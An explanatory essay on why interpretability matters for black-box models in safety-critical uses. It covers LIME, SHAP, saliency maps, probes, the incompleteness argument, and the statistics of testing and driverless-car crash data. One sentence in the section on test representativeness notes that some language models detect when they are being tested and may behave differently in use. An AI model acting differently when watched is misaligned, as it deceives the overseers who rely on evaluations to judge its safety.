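# Why interpretability matters for black-box machine learning in safety-critical decisions

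## What is a black-box model, and what would it mean to understand one?

A black-box model is a computer model whose calculation from input to output people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Interpretability is how well someone can explain a model's workings in terms the listener understands. Hospitals use models to flag patients at risk, courts consult them before setting bail, banks score loan applicants with them and carmakers use them to steer vehicles. The people who answer for these decisions often cannot find out how the model arrived at its output. Many researchers think this is dangerous, and that nobody should rely on a model for such purposes without understanding how it calculates its answer from the input.

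### What a test score measures

Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with examples. An engineer collects cases with known answers, such as chest X-rays with diagnoses, and runs a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the answers as closely as possible. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses the example of predicting someone's salary from age and years of schooling. A linear model multiplies age by one parameter and schooling by another and adds the results, so anyone can read off how much an extra year of schooling adds to the predicted salary. A deep neural network passes the inputs through many layers of small calculations, with millions or billions of parameters, and no single parameter gives the effect of schooling or age.

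To test the fit, the engineer randomly splits the examples into a training set and a test set before starting. The engineer fits the model using only the training set, then scores it by its accuracy on the test set. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the usual scores can be computed from the predictions and correct answers alone, without examining how the model produced those predictions.

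*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a flaw that testing can miss. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore classify the pictures correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. A test set split off at random has the same patterns, so all three rules do well on it too, and adding more pictures of the same sort would not show which rule the network uses. This network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around.

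Position is a shortcut here, meaning a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. The rearranged pictures are a small case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it meets in use. A good score eliminates every rule that fails on data like the training data, but it does not show which of the remaining rules the model follows. Tests on deliberately altered data can eliminate more of them. Randomising the size of the shapes would show whether the model counts pixels, but somebody has to think of varying size first. Large modern networks have the same problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, notes that two models with identical behaviour may use radically different computations,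 one robust and the other brittle.

### Secret models and complex ones

The term "black box" covers two problems that call for different remedies. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. Her example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. Conversely, a large neural network can be incomprehensible even when all its parameters are public. Rudner and Toner think "black box" is not quite the right term for such networks, since researchers can see all the numbers and understand the arithmetic.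 But they lack a link from the numbers to concepts people care about.

With a complex but open model, an outsider at least knows which variables go in and can run experiments on it. With a secret model, the outsider may not be able to run it at all. A court order could open a secret model such as COMPAS to inspection, but it would not make a network with a billion parameters easier to understand.

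Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can kill or seriously injure people, destroy property or badly damage the environment. Pacemakers and nuclear plant controls are standard examples, and a model that helps choose a treatment or detect pedestrians clearly qualifies too. Loan and bail decisions fit the definition less well, but writers on interpretability usually group them with medical decisions as "high-stakes" because a single error can seriously harm someone. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) traces part of the trouble with using machine learning for such decisions to the field's origins in low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising. In a high-stakes decision, even one false positive or false negative could be too many.

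### Reading a model whole

The most complete way to understand a model is to read all of it. Rudin prints one that fits in a sentence. It predicts that a released person will be arrested within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors at any age; otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found this rule list in data from Florida. Anyone who reads the rules can dispute them, for example because they treat young men differently from young women. Oddly, they also predict no arrest for a woman of 20 with two priors, but an arrest for the same woman a year later. A reader can find this inconsistency in a minute, but couldn't find it from an accuracy score.

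Another of Rudin's examples is a point score with five lines. Four lines add a point each, for things like being 18 to 24 at release, and the fifth subtracts a point for being 40 or over. The total ranges from −1 to 4, which corresponds to a risk of arrest between 11.9% and 95.3%. Rule lists and point scores of this size are readable models, meaning that their form is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation.

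For anything much larger, people rely on partial explanations. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why a bank refused a particular applicant. A global explanation describes the model's general patterns, such as how much weight it gives income across all applicants. Neither can replace the other, because a feature that matters a lot overall may not affect a particular decision. Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model is trained.

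### Feature attribution: LIME

Feature attribution, the commonest sort of post-hoc explanation, gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. If a model predicts flu, the attribution might show sneezing and headache counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no access to the model's insides. For a text classifier it goes like this:

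1. Take the document in question and list its words, each of them "present".
2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random.
3. Run the black-box model on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that lightly altered copies count for more.
5. Fit a small linear model to these weighted results, with a cap of perhaps ten words. The weights on those words are the explanation.

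LIME relies on the idea that a very crooked function can look nearly straight close up. But if the model's output bends sharply even near the case in question, no linear model will describe it well. The choice of parts used to explain the input also matters. For images, LIME switches patches of the picture on and off, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that patches could never explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

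A demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how a test score can mislead people. A classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the researchers tested the classifier on new web pages about the two subjects, it got 57.3% right, where coin-flipping would get about 50%. After people removed many of the misleading features, a retrained version scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the new pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by the original test score would have picked the classifier that did worse on new pages.

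### Feature attribution: SHAP

Features often overlap or interact, which makes it unclear how to divide credit for the output among them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The paper's method, SHAP, adds the features one at a time, measures how much the output changes at each step, and averages each feature's contribution over every possible order.

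One of their test cases is small enough to work by hand. Three men answer quiz questions and win as many dollars as the best of them has right answers. A gets 5 right, B gets 4 and C gets none, so they win $5. Treat the men as three features and the winnings as the model's output:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 | 0 |
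| B, C, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3** | **2** | **0** |

The team would have won just as much without B, but he still gets $2 of credit because in half of the orderings he arrives before A and his 4 counts. The shares add up exactly to the output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

In symbols, let n be the number of features and v(S) the output when only the features in the set S are known. The share of feature i is the sum, over every set S that leaves i out, of

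|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up feature scores in this way, only this formula satisfies local accuracy and two other requirements: absent features get no credit, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution.

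Most real models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP uses the model's average output given the known features. Software commonly estimates this average by treating the features as independent. The number of sets of features also doubles with each added feature, passing a million at twenty features, so in practice programs use a sample of these sets.

A SHAP score is also easy to misread. Another of Lundberg and Lee's cases is a sickness score that equals 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, whichever symptom is counted first adds 5 and the other subtracts 3, so each symptom's SHAP score is the average, +1. Curing the cough would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5, but a doctor might take the cough's +1 to mean that curing it would lower the score.

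### Saliency maps and probes

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over its pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute it from the gradient, which measures how fast the score for a class such as "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly. The bright pixels are those where a slight change would move the score most. The method takes little computation because one backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Rudner and Toner describe a map for a picture of a sailboat in which part of the influence comes from the ocean. This is useful to know, but the map does not show what the network computes from the water.

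A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to test what information it contains. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. For example, researchers might feed sentences to a network that rates texts as positive or negative and record the numbers at one of its layers. They label each word as a noun, verb and so on, train the probe to predict the labels from the recorded numbers alone, and score it on words not used in training. If the probe does well, that layer carries information about grammar.

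A probe can predict a property from a network's internal activity even if the network does not use that property. Belinkov reports an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' internal activity. To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to alter or delete the relevant internal activity and see whether the output changes. Mechanistic interpretability takes this approach. Barez and colleagues, who survey the field, warn that its findings take considerable resources to obtain and are often incomplete.

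### Several properties under one name

All of these methods produce explanations that people can inspect but that may be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how closely it matches what the model computed. For example, a program trained on human-written justifications can produce fluent reasons for another model's decisions, but those reasons may have no connection to how the model made them. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. Researchers disagree about how much common attributions leave out.

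"Interpretable" also has several meanings. Lipton distinguishes at least three kinds of transparency. Simulatability means that a person can work through the model's entire calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each part of the model has its own meaning. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it always settles on a single solution. Post-hoc explanation differs from all three because it can be useful without showing how the model works.

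A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model with thousands of inputs has a well-understood training procedure, yet nobody can hold the whole model in mind, and a compact neural network may be easier to work through than a very deep decision tree. Even a single weight can mislead. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. He adds that human experts have none of the three kinds of transparency. A doctor who explains a diagnosis is giving a post-hoc explanation. A hospital therefore learns very little from hearing that a model is interpretable until someone specifies which property is meant and for what purpose.

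Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to cases where a model's test score doesn't reflect the real consequences of using it. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim similarly trace it to what people have failed to state formally about the task. In safety-critical decisions, people want interpretability for four purposes. Verifying that the system meets its requirements calls for knowledge of the model as a whole. Catching errors often involves a single case, where a clinician or a driver decides in the moment whether to accept an output. Guarding against bias requires knowing which features influence the output, including proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for others, as a postcode can for race. Improving the model requires finding a faulty pattern precisely enough to remove it.

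## Why would an incomplete list of failure scenarios call for explanation?

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, note that people want machine-learning systems to be safe and fair as well as accurate. Often, nobody can define safety or fairness in a way that a computer can measure. Engineers cannot list every test a semi-autonomous car should pass, and a bank cannot list every hidden factor that might make its credit scores discriminatory. In such cases, Doshi-Velez and Kim write, people fall back on interpretability. If a system can explain its reasoning, someone can check whether that reasoning is sound.

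### Failures that nobody has listed

"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" bases its safety argument on the premise that "one cannot create a complete list of scenarios in which the system may fail". This premise covers everything that could go wrong in use, not only gaps in the training data. A carmaker may know exactly which recordings it used for training, and keep adding more, without knowing every combination of weather, road layout and human behaviour in which the car would do something dangerous. The premise also concerns the "end-to-end system", which includes the sensors and other software around the model. These parts can fail in combination even if each works as its designers intended.

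Doshi-Velez and Kim give two reasons why nobody can test such a system completely. There may be too many inputs to try, and people may be unable to flag all the bad outputs. A medical model with only 30 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the patient smokes or has a fever, has 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible input combinations. A fast computer could run the model on all of them, but a doctor judging one recommendation per second, nonstop, would need 34 years to identify the wrong ones. Each additional input doubles the number of combinations. For images, even running the model on every input is infeasible. A ten-by-ten picture made of black and white pixels has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible versions, which would take about 40 trillion years to process at a billion per second. Most of these pictures are meaningless, and most combinations of the medical inputs never occur in a patient, but nobody can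 say in advance exactly which inputs the system will receive.

### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the problem incompleteness, a gap between what people want from a system and what they have managed to state formally. They contrast it with uncertainty, which can be quantified. A system that combines several sensor readings to locate a missile may get the position wrong, but engineers can calculate the likely size of the error and allow for it. Statisticians can similarly estimate how much a small data set limits a model's accuracy.

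Incompleteness rules out such a calculation because the formal problem leaves out something that matters. Suppose a hospital trains a model to choose treatments that lower blood pressure but leaves side effects out of the objective. More data will make the model better at lowering blood pressure and shrink the error bars, but those error bars will never include the harm from side effects. This matters for regulation too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that general-purpose AI will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

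Safety is one of five cases in which Doshi-Velez and Kim see incompleteness. Another is scientific understanding. Scientists want knowledge, but they have no formula for it that a computer could maximise, so they ask for explanations and learn from those. A third is ethics, where people's idea of fairness may be too abstract to program in full, and they may overlook some biases. For example, developers unintentionally built gender bias into word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, and people noticed it only later.

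The fourth case is a mismatched objective, where the system optimizes a proxy for the real goal. A clinical system might select the drug that best controls cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking it. Finally, two goals may conflict even if people have defined both precisely. For example, protecting patients' privacy may make predictions less accurate. People may then have to decide case by case how much of one to give up for the other.

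Explanation seems more useful in some of these cases than in others. If a doctor notices that the cholesterol model ignores whether patients take their pills, engineers can add this to the objective and close that gap. But when a hospital has to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy, an explanation could at most show what the model currently trades away. Doshi-Velez and Kim also acknowledge that researchers on fairness and privacy have made progress without interpretability by defining these goals formally. The need for explanation can therefore shrink as people learn to state more of what they want.

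### The argument in steps

The safety argument can be set out like this:

1. For a complex task, nobody can list every scenario in which the system may fail, or test it in all of them.
2. A system can therefore pass every test that people give it and still fail dangerously in a scenario that nobody tested.
3. An explanation presents the system's reasoning in terms that a person understands.
4. A person who sees the reasoning can recognise some faults that nobody had thought to test for.
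5. Explanation can therefore expose some dangerous faults that tests miss.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Doshi-Velez and Kim leave largely implicit. They ask when explanation is "necessary and appropriate", but conclude only that explanations are "one of ways" to make the effects of these gaps visible. To show that explanation is necessary, they would need the further premise that no other method would make the system safe enough.

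Later that year, Doshi-Velez and a group of lawyers and scientists compared explanation with two other methods, mathematical guarantees and statistics on a system's results, in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017). Guarantees are best where people can state both the problem and the solution formally, as in encryption, but most problems can't be stated that way. Statistics work where people can define a bad outcome completely and can tolerate waiting until a few have occurred. Explanation suits problems that people have specified only in part, and for some of these it "might be the only available tool".

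An incomplete list of failure scenarios does not by itself prevent anyone from measuring a self-driving car's safety, because people can count crashes without listing their causes. A fleet that drives millions of miles in ordinary traffic will meet many scenarios that no engineer thought of, and its crash rate will reflect them. But very rare failures take enormous mileage to show up, and the rate may change when driving conditions do. The argument for explanation works by elimination, and it looks convincing for a self-driving car because nobody can define safe driving completely and nobody wants to wait for crashes. Explanation becomes necessary, though, only if the problems with counting are serious for the system in question and people have no acceptable alternative, such as leaving the decision to a human or doing without the model.

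### Systems that need no explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim think some systems don't need explaining. An explanation isn't worth the effort if a wrong answer has no significant consequences, as when an ad server picks a dull advertisement. They also exempt systems for problems that people have studied well and validated in real applications, even if the system is imperfect. Their examples include aircraft collision avoidance, which is highly safety-critical.

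Nobody has a complete list of the ways a collision-avoidance system could fail either. If people may trust it anyway, then neither an incomplete list nor high stakes are enough to create a need for explanation. That need depends on how much other evidence people have. For collision avoidance, they have years of study and use, and engineers have since proved some properties of neural networks designed for the same job. The argument for explanation is strongest for a new diagnostic model, which has no such record and can acquire one only through use on patients while nobody understands it.

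Society usually holds people to a less demanding standard. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that it generally obliges someone to explain a decision if the decision affects another person, there is some value in knowing whether it was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect an error. Courts don't normally make a defendant explain until the other side has alleged a mistake. The safety argument is that untested scenarios are themselves a reason for suspicion, so an explanation is needed before anyone suspects a particular mistake. Explanations also take time. Hospitals require new doctors to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but they don't require this of experienced doctors, who make fewer mistakes and could be seeing more patients.

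### Earlier versions of the argument

Engineers had made much the same case for decades. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post by Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, collects several examples. Boden asked in 1977 for programs to be "intelligible and explicit" so that humans would stay in control. Whitby wrote in 1996 that testing a neural network on a number of cases could show people that it worked, but they would typically never know exactly how. Nusser reported in 2009 that experts in safety-related fields distrusted such networks even when they were very accurate on the available data, because nobody could prove they would perform well on all possible combinations of inputs.

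Fox (1993) came closest to Doshi-Velez and Kim's premise. Fox argued that hazard analysis, formal specification and rigorous testing all rely on designers to predict the circumstances in which people will use the system, which is unrealistic given the countless interactions that can occur. Explanations have the same weakness if readers can spot only the hazards they can imagine.

In Muehlhauser's cautious summary of the common view, black-box testing gives some confidence in a system, and transparency allows additional methods of checking. Muehlhauser then questions what makes a system transparent. A program with 200 logical rules may be easier to understand than a network of 200 linked probabilities, but it's unclear whether this still holds with 100,000 of each. Some of what people call transparency may also come from a good user interface and have little to do with the model.

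The roboticist Alan Winfield praised the post but wanted something stronger. In *Part 1* of a blog series on autonomous systems, Winfield (2017) describes work on a standard under which it should always be possible to find out why a system made a particular decision. This would help investigators after an accident. But the reason for one past decision does not tell them much about scenarios that have not happened yet, and for those they need an account of how the system behaves in general.

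### Does seeing the inside help?

In *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, a forum thread about Muehlhauser's post, one commenter thought that seeing a program's source code makes safety reviewers worse at their job, because they trust function names and programmers' notes and skip the tests that would have shown these to be wrong. The commenter proposed that two teams build the same system separately and then test each other's version without seeing the source code.

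Another commenter answered with quicksort, a standard sorting method. Quicksort picks one item, separates the others into smaller and larger ones, and repeats this on each group. A list of 1,000 items in random order takes about 11,000 comparisons on average. But if quicksort always picks the smallest item left, each round removes only one item, and the total is 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons. A tester who tries a thousand random lists will almost certainly never see this. Someone who reads the program can work out a list that causes it, and could use that list to attack a system that depends on fast sorting.

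The sceptic objected that serious testers don't just use random lists and would soon find the problem. This is plausible for the simplest version of quicksort, which always picks the first item and is slowest on a list already in order, since most testers would think of trying an ordered list. If the program picks items by a less obvious rule, the easiest way to find a list that slows it down is to read the rule. The example therefore supports the claim that inspection can find faults that testing is likely to miss. However, quicksort is a few lines long and programmers understand it completely, and neither is true of a large neural network.

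The sceptic offered no data on reviewers, but there is some evidence of similar mistakes in machine learning. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, describe how researchers trusted saliency maps partly because the maps showed what the researchers expected. Many of the methods later turned out to draw similar maps for a trained network and one with random parameters.

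### What a partial explanation leaves out

Even a careful reader can only find a fault that the explanation includes. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that simple explanations of complex models always leave something out. It measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes the same outputs. If a much simpler explanation matched the model's output for every input, it would itself be a shorter program for the model, which contradicts the definition. So any explanation that is much simpler than the model must be wrong about at least one input. That input may be a harmless oddity or the one case in which the model's decision kills someone, and we can't tell which from the proof.

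Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the picture. They prove that, apart from comparatively small terms,

prediction error + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the task.

The error here is the average logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text. The complexity of the task is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. If the task is complex enough and the model is good at it, a completely faithful explanation will be too long for anyone to read. Suzuki and Wang advise giving up on complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

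This is sensible advice if a bank wants to know whether its loan model relies on race. It is less helpful for unforeseen hazards, because someone has to choose the important parts before anyone knows what the hazards are. Doshi-Velez and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They think AI systems can usually provide the explanations the law requires, but mainly when people know in advance which terms the explanation should use. Engineers can then train the system to translate its inputs, such as thousands of entries in a medical record, into terms such as "diabetes". If a new factor comes up later, the system's explanations may have no term for it. For example, nobody can find the proxies for age in a data set that never recorded age. This kind of explanation therefore depends on a list made in advance, even though explanation was supposed to help because people could not list everything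 in advance.

### One rule can cover half a billion cases

The best reply is that a general statement about a model can cover a huge number of untested cases, even if it leaves a lot out. In the earlier example of a medical model with 30 yes-or-no inputs, one input might record whether the patient is under 40. If an engineer studies the model and finds that it recommends sending every patient under 40 home, that finding gives the model's output for half of all the combinations, or 536,870,912 of them. A doctor who hears it will probably think at once of a 30-year-old with a heart attack, even if no such patient was in the test set and nobody had listed the scenario. Testing would reveal the same fault only if someone included a seriously ill young patient and noticed that the recommendation was wrong.

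*Explaining Explanations* (2018) uses this idea to define an explanation as more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. A local explanation scores poorly by this measure, but it can still suggest a problem to investigate. Kim and Doshi-Velez imagine a person who asks why a model recognised a cash machine in a photograph and sees that the highlighted pixels are on the customer in front of it. The person finds this flaw without having looked for it. Someone who monitors a system's results, by contrast, generally has to decide beforehand what to record.

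Explanations can also suggest new tests. Once researchers suspected that the network in the star-and-moon example relied on position, they knew to move the shapes. Even knowing where the data came from can help. Kim and Doshi-Velez point out that if engineers trained a car to follow lanes in sunny places, it's worth checking whether it can do so in snow. The engineers still have to run the check, since the car may drive well there. Even a partly right explanation can be useful, because the test will expose the mistake.

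But it is much easier to show that a model has a fault than to show that it has none. One true statement about the under-40s is enough to reject the medical model. To declare it safe, the engineer would have to know that no other part of the model does anything comparable, which requires a complete account of everything that affects the decision. With a short rule list, a person can read all the rules. For large networks, Barez and colleagues think that people need to study the internal mechanisms to verify that a model lacks a capability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Such studies are often incomplete, so explanation is currently more useful for finding dangerous models than for certifying safe ones.

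### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

Most of Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper is about how to find out whether readers really do notice faults, which is a question about people. In 2017, researchers usually either showed that a system was useful in some application and took this as proof that it was interpretable, or declared that a type of model, such as a rule list, was interpretable and then tried to make it more accurate. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied too much on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation.

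The most demanding level, called application-grounded, uses real experts and real tasks. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers should give it to doctors who are making diagnoses and see whether they catch more errors. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by another person would help them. Such experiments are expensive and take up busy specialists' time, so researchers may give the experts a shorter or simpler version of the task.

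Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Researchers might show participants two explanations and ask which is better, or give them an explanation and an input and ask them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a harder variant, participants say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different output. Researchers can recruit many people and isolate one factor at a time, for example by testing which explanations people understand best when in a hurry.

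Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers instead measure a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features in a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the proxy is a good one. Otherwise, researchers may make decision trees shallower without knowing whether anyone understands them better.

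To connect the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method of explanation. One entry might record how well a decision tree with fewer than four levels helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Researchers could then look for patterns that predict which methods will work for a new task. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest some likely factors, such as how much time the reader has and what is incomplete about the problem. A nurse at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while someone investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. Filling in the table would be expensive, since every entry requires an experiment in a real application.

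The safety argument needs evidence from the most demanding level. Lay people who can predict a model's output have understood something about it, but they may still not recognise a dangerous recommendation. Even an experiment with experts can only approximate the search for unknown faults, because researchers have to know about a fault to score whether anyone finds it. They can plant faults without telling the experts what to look for, but real hazards may be stranger than the ones researchers think to plant.

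Later authors have kept asking for this sort of evidence. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that researchers can mislead themselves if they rely on unverified intuitions about a model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes assessing human understanding as part of a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. People would have to state what they understand about the system and which simplifications they rely on, so that others could judge whether this is sufficient for the decision. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the assumption that understanding a network's mechanisms makes it safer was still "largely untested".

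## Can testing or mathematical proof show that a model is safe without anyone understanding it?

Explanation is necessary only if no other method would make a system safe enough. Testing and mathematical proof are the obvious alternatives, and neither requires anyone to understand how the model works. Testing can show that a model rarely fails under the conditions of the test, but showing that it almost never fails takes an impractical amount of testing. A proof can cover every possible input, but it can only show that the model meets a requirement someone has been able to write down.

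### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each case, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find which failure rates a clean run rules out, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. So after n cases with no failures, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For a diagnostic model that gets 300 out of 300 cases right, the bound is 1%. A model that failed on 1% of patients or more would have had less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 right.

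Testing can therefore show that a model meets a modest safety target. If a hospital will accept one dangerous recommendation in 10,000, it needs to test the model on 30,000 cases and find no dangerous recommendations. Doctors could check that many cases in 500 hours, at one minute per case.

Testing is much harder in aviation, where the usual target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, think this target is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need three billion test hours without a failure to show that a system meets the target, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine.

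In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. A single unit that just met this target would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 units running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

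Littlewood and Strigini give a rule of thumb for an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a system. After t hours without a failure, the chance that the system lasts another s hours is t/(t + s). So it has a 50:50 chance of lasting as long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of lasting a billion more is about one in a million. Anyone confident that it will last that long must have got nearly all of that confidence from something other than the test.

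Littlewood and Strigini consider several sources of confidence besides understanding the design. One is a development method's track record, but after eight successes in eight attempts, an observer with no other evidence should put the chance of a ninth at only 9/10. Engineers can also build several versions separately and let them vote, but this helps only so much because the versions tend to fail together on inputs that are difficult for all of them. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to demonstrate such extreme reliability for complex software before use, even by combining all the evidence. Explanation faces the same objection, since nobody has shown that reading a model could justify confidence in a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

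Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found this basic message still valid. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that checks the answers.

### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

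This is the best case, because even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only about a 22% chance of getting that far without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, and that the same 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, asked why anyone should assume only 100 cars. Driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, 100,000 cars would cover the distance in 14 years.

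Injury rates are easier to test because injuries are more common than deaths. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving just under four million miles without an injury. In practice some crashes will injure people, and the fleet would then need more miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about either deaths or injuries before the cars go into general use.

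### Tests have to resemble what comes later

The 3/n rule assumes that the tested cases are a fair sample of those the model will meet. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much less reliable at one site than at another. Thousands of cases without a failure at one hospital do not put a bound on the failure rate at another with different scanners and sicker patients.

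Even a fair sample can miss a serious fault. Suppose a model gives the wrong treatment to every patient with a condition that affects one person in 1,000. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, so it has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests. The hospital's 1% bound would still be correct, because it applies to the failure rate across all patients, not to the rate for each condition.

Fixing one fault in a model may also introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make the system. Strictly speaking, the count of cases without a failure should therefore restart after each change. Some language models also detect when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may not represent their behaviour in use.

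### What driverless fleets have shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the company that grew out of it, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Its cars rely on neural networks. Researchers can count the cars' crashes even though, as Barez and colleagues write, people specify how such networks learn but not what they learn.

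Waymo compared its cars with human drivers over the same distance in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, regardless of who was at fault. That is 841 fewer crashes, or roughly 185 instead of the approximately 1,025 expected with human drivers. Its cars were also in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent nonprofit, published its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Because companies must report even minor bumps, IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes were serious enough that the police would normally hear of them. They counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), this was 68% fewer per mile than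 human drivers had in the same cities, and injury crashes were 81% lower. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the crash data covered July 2021 to December 2024 and that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

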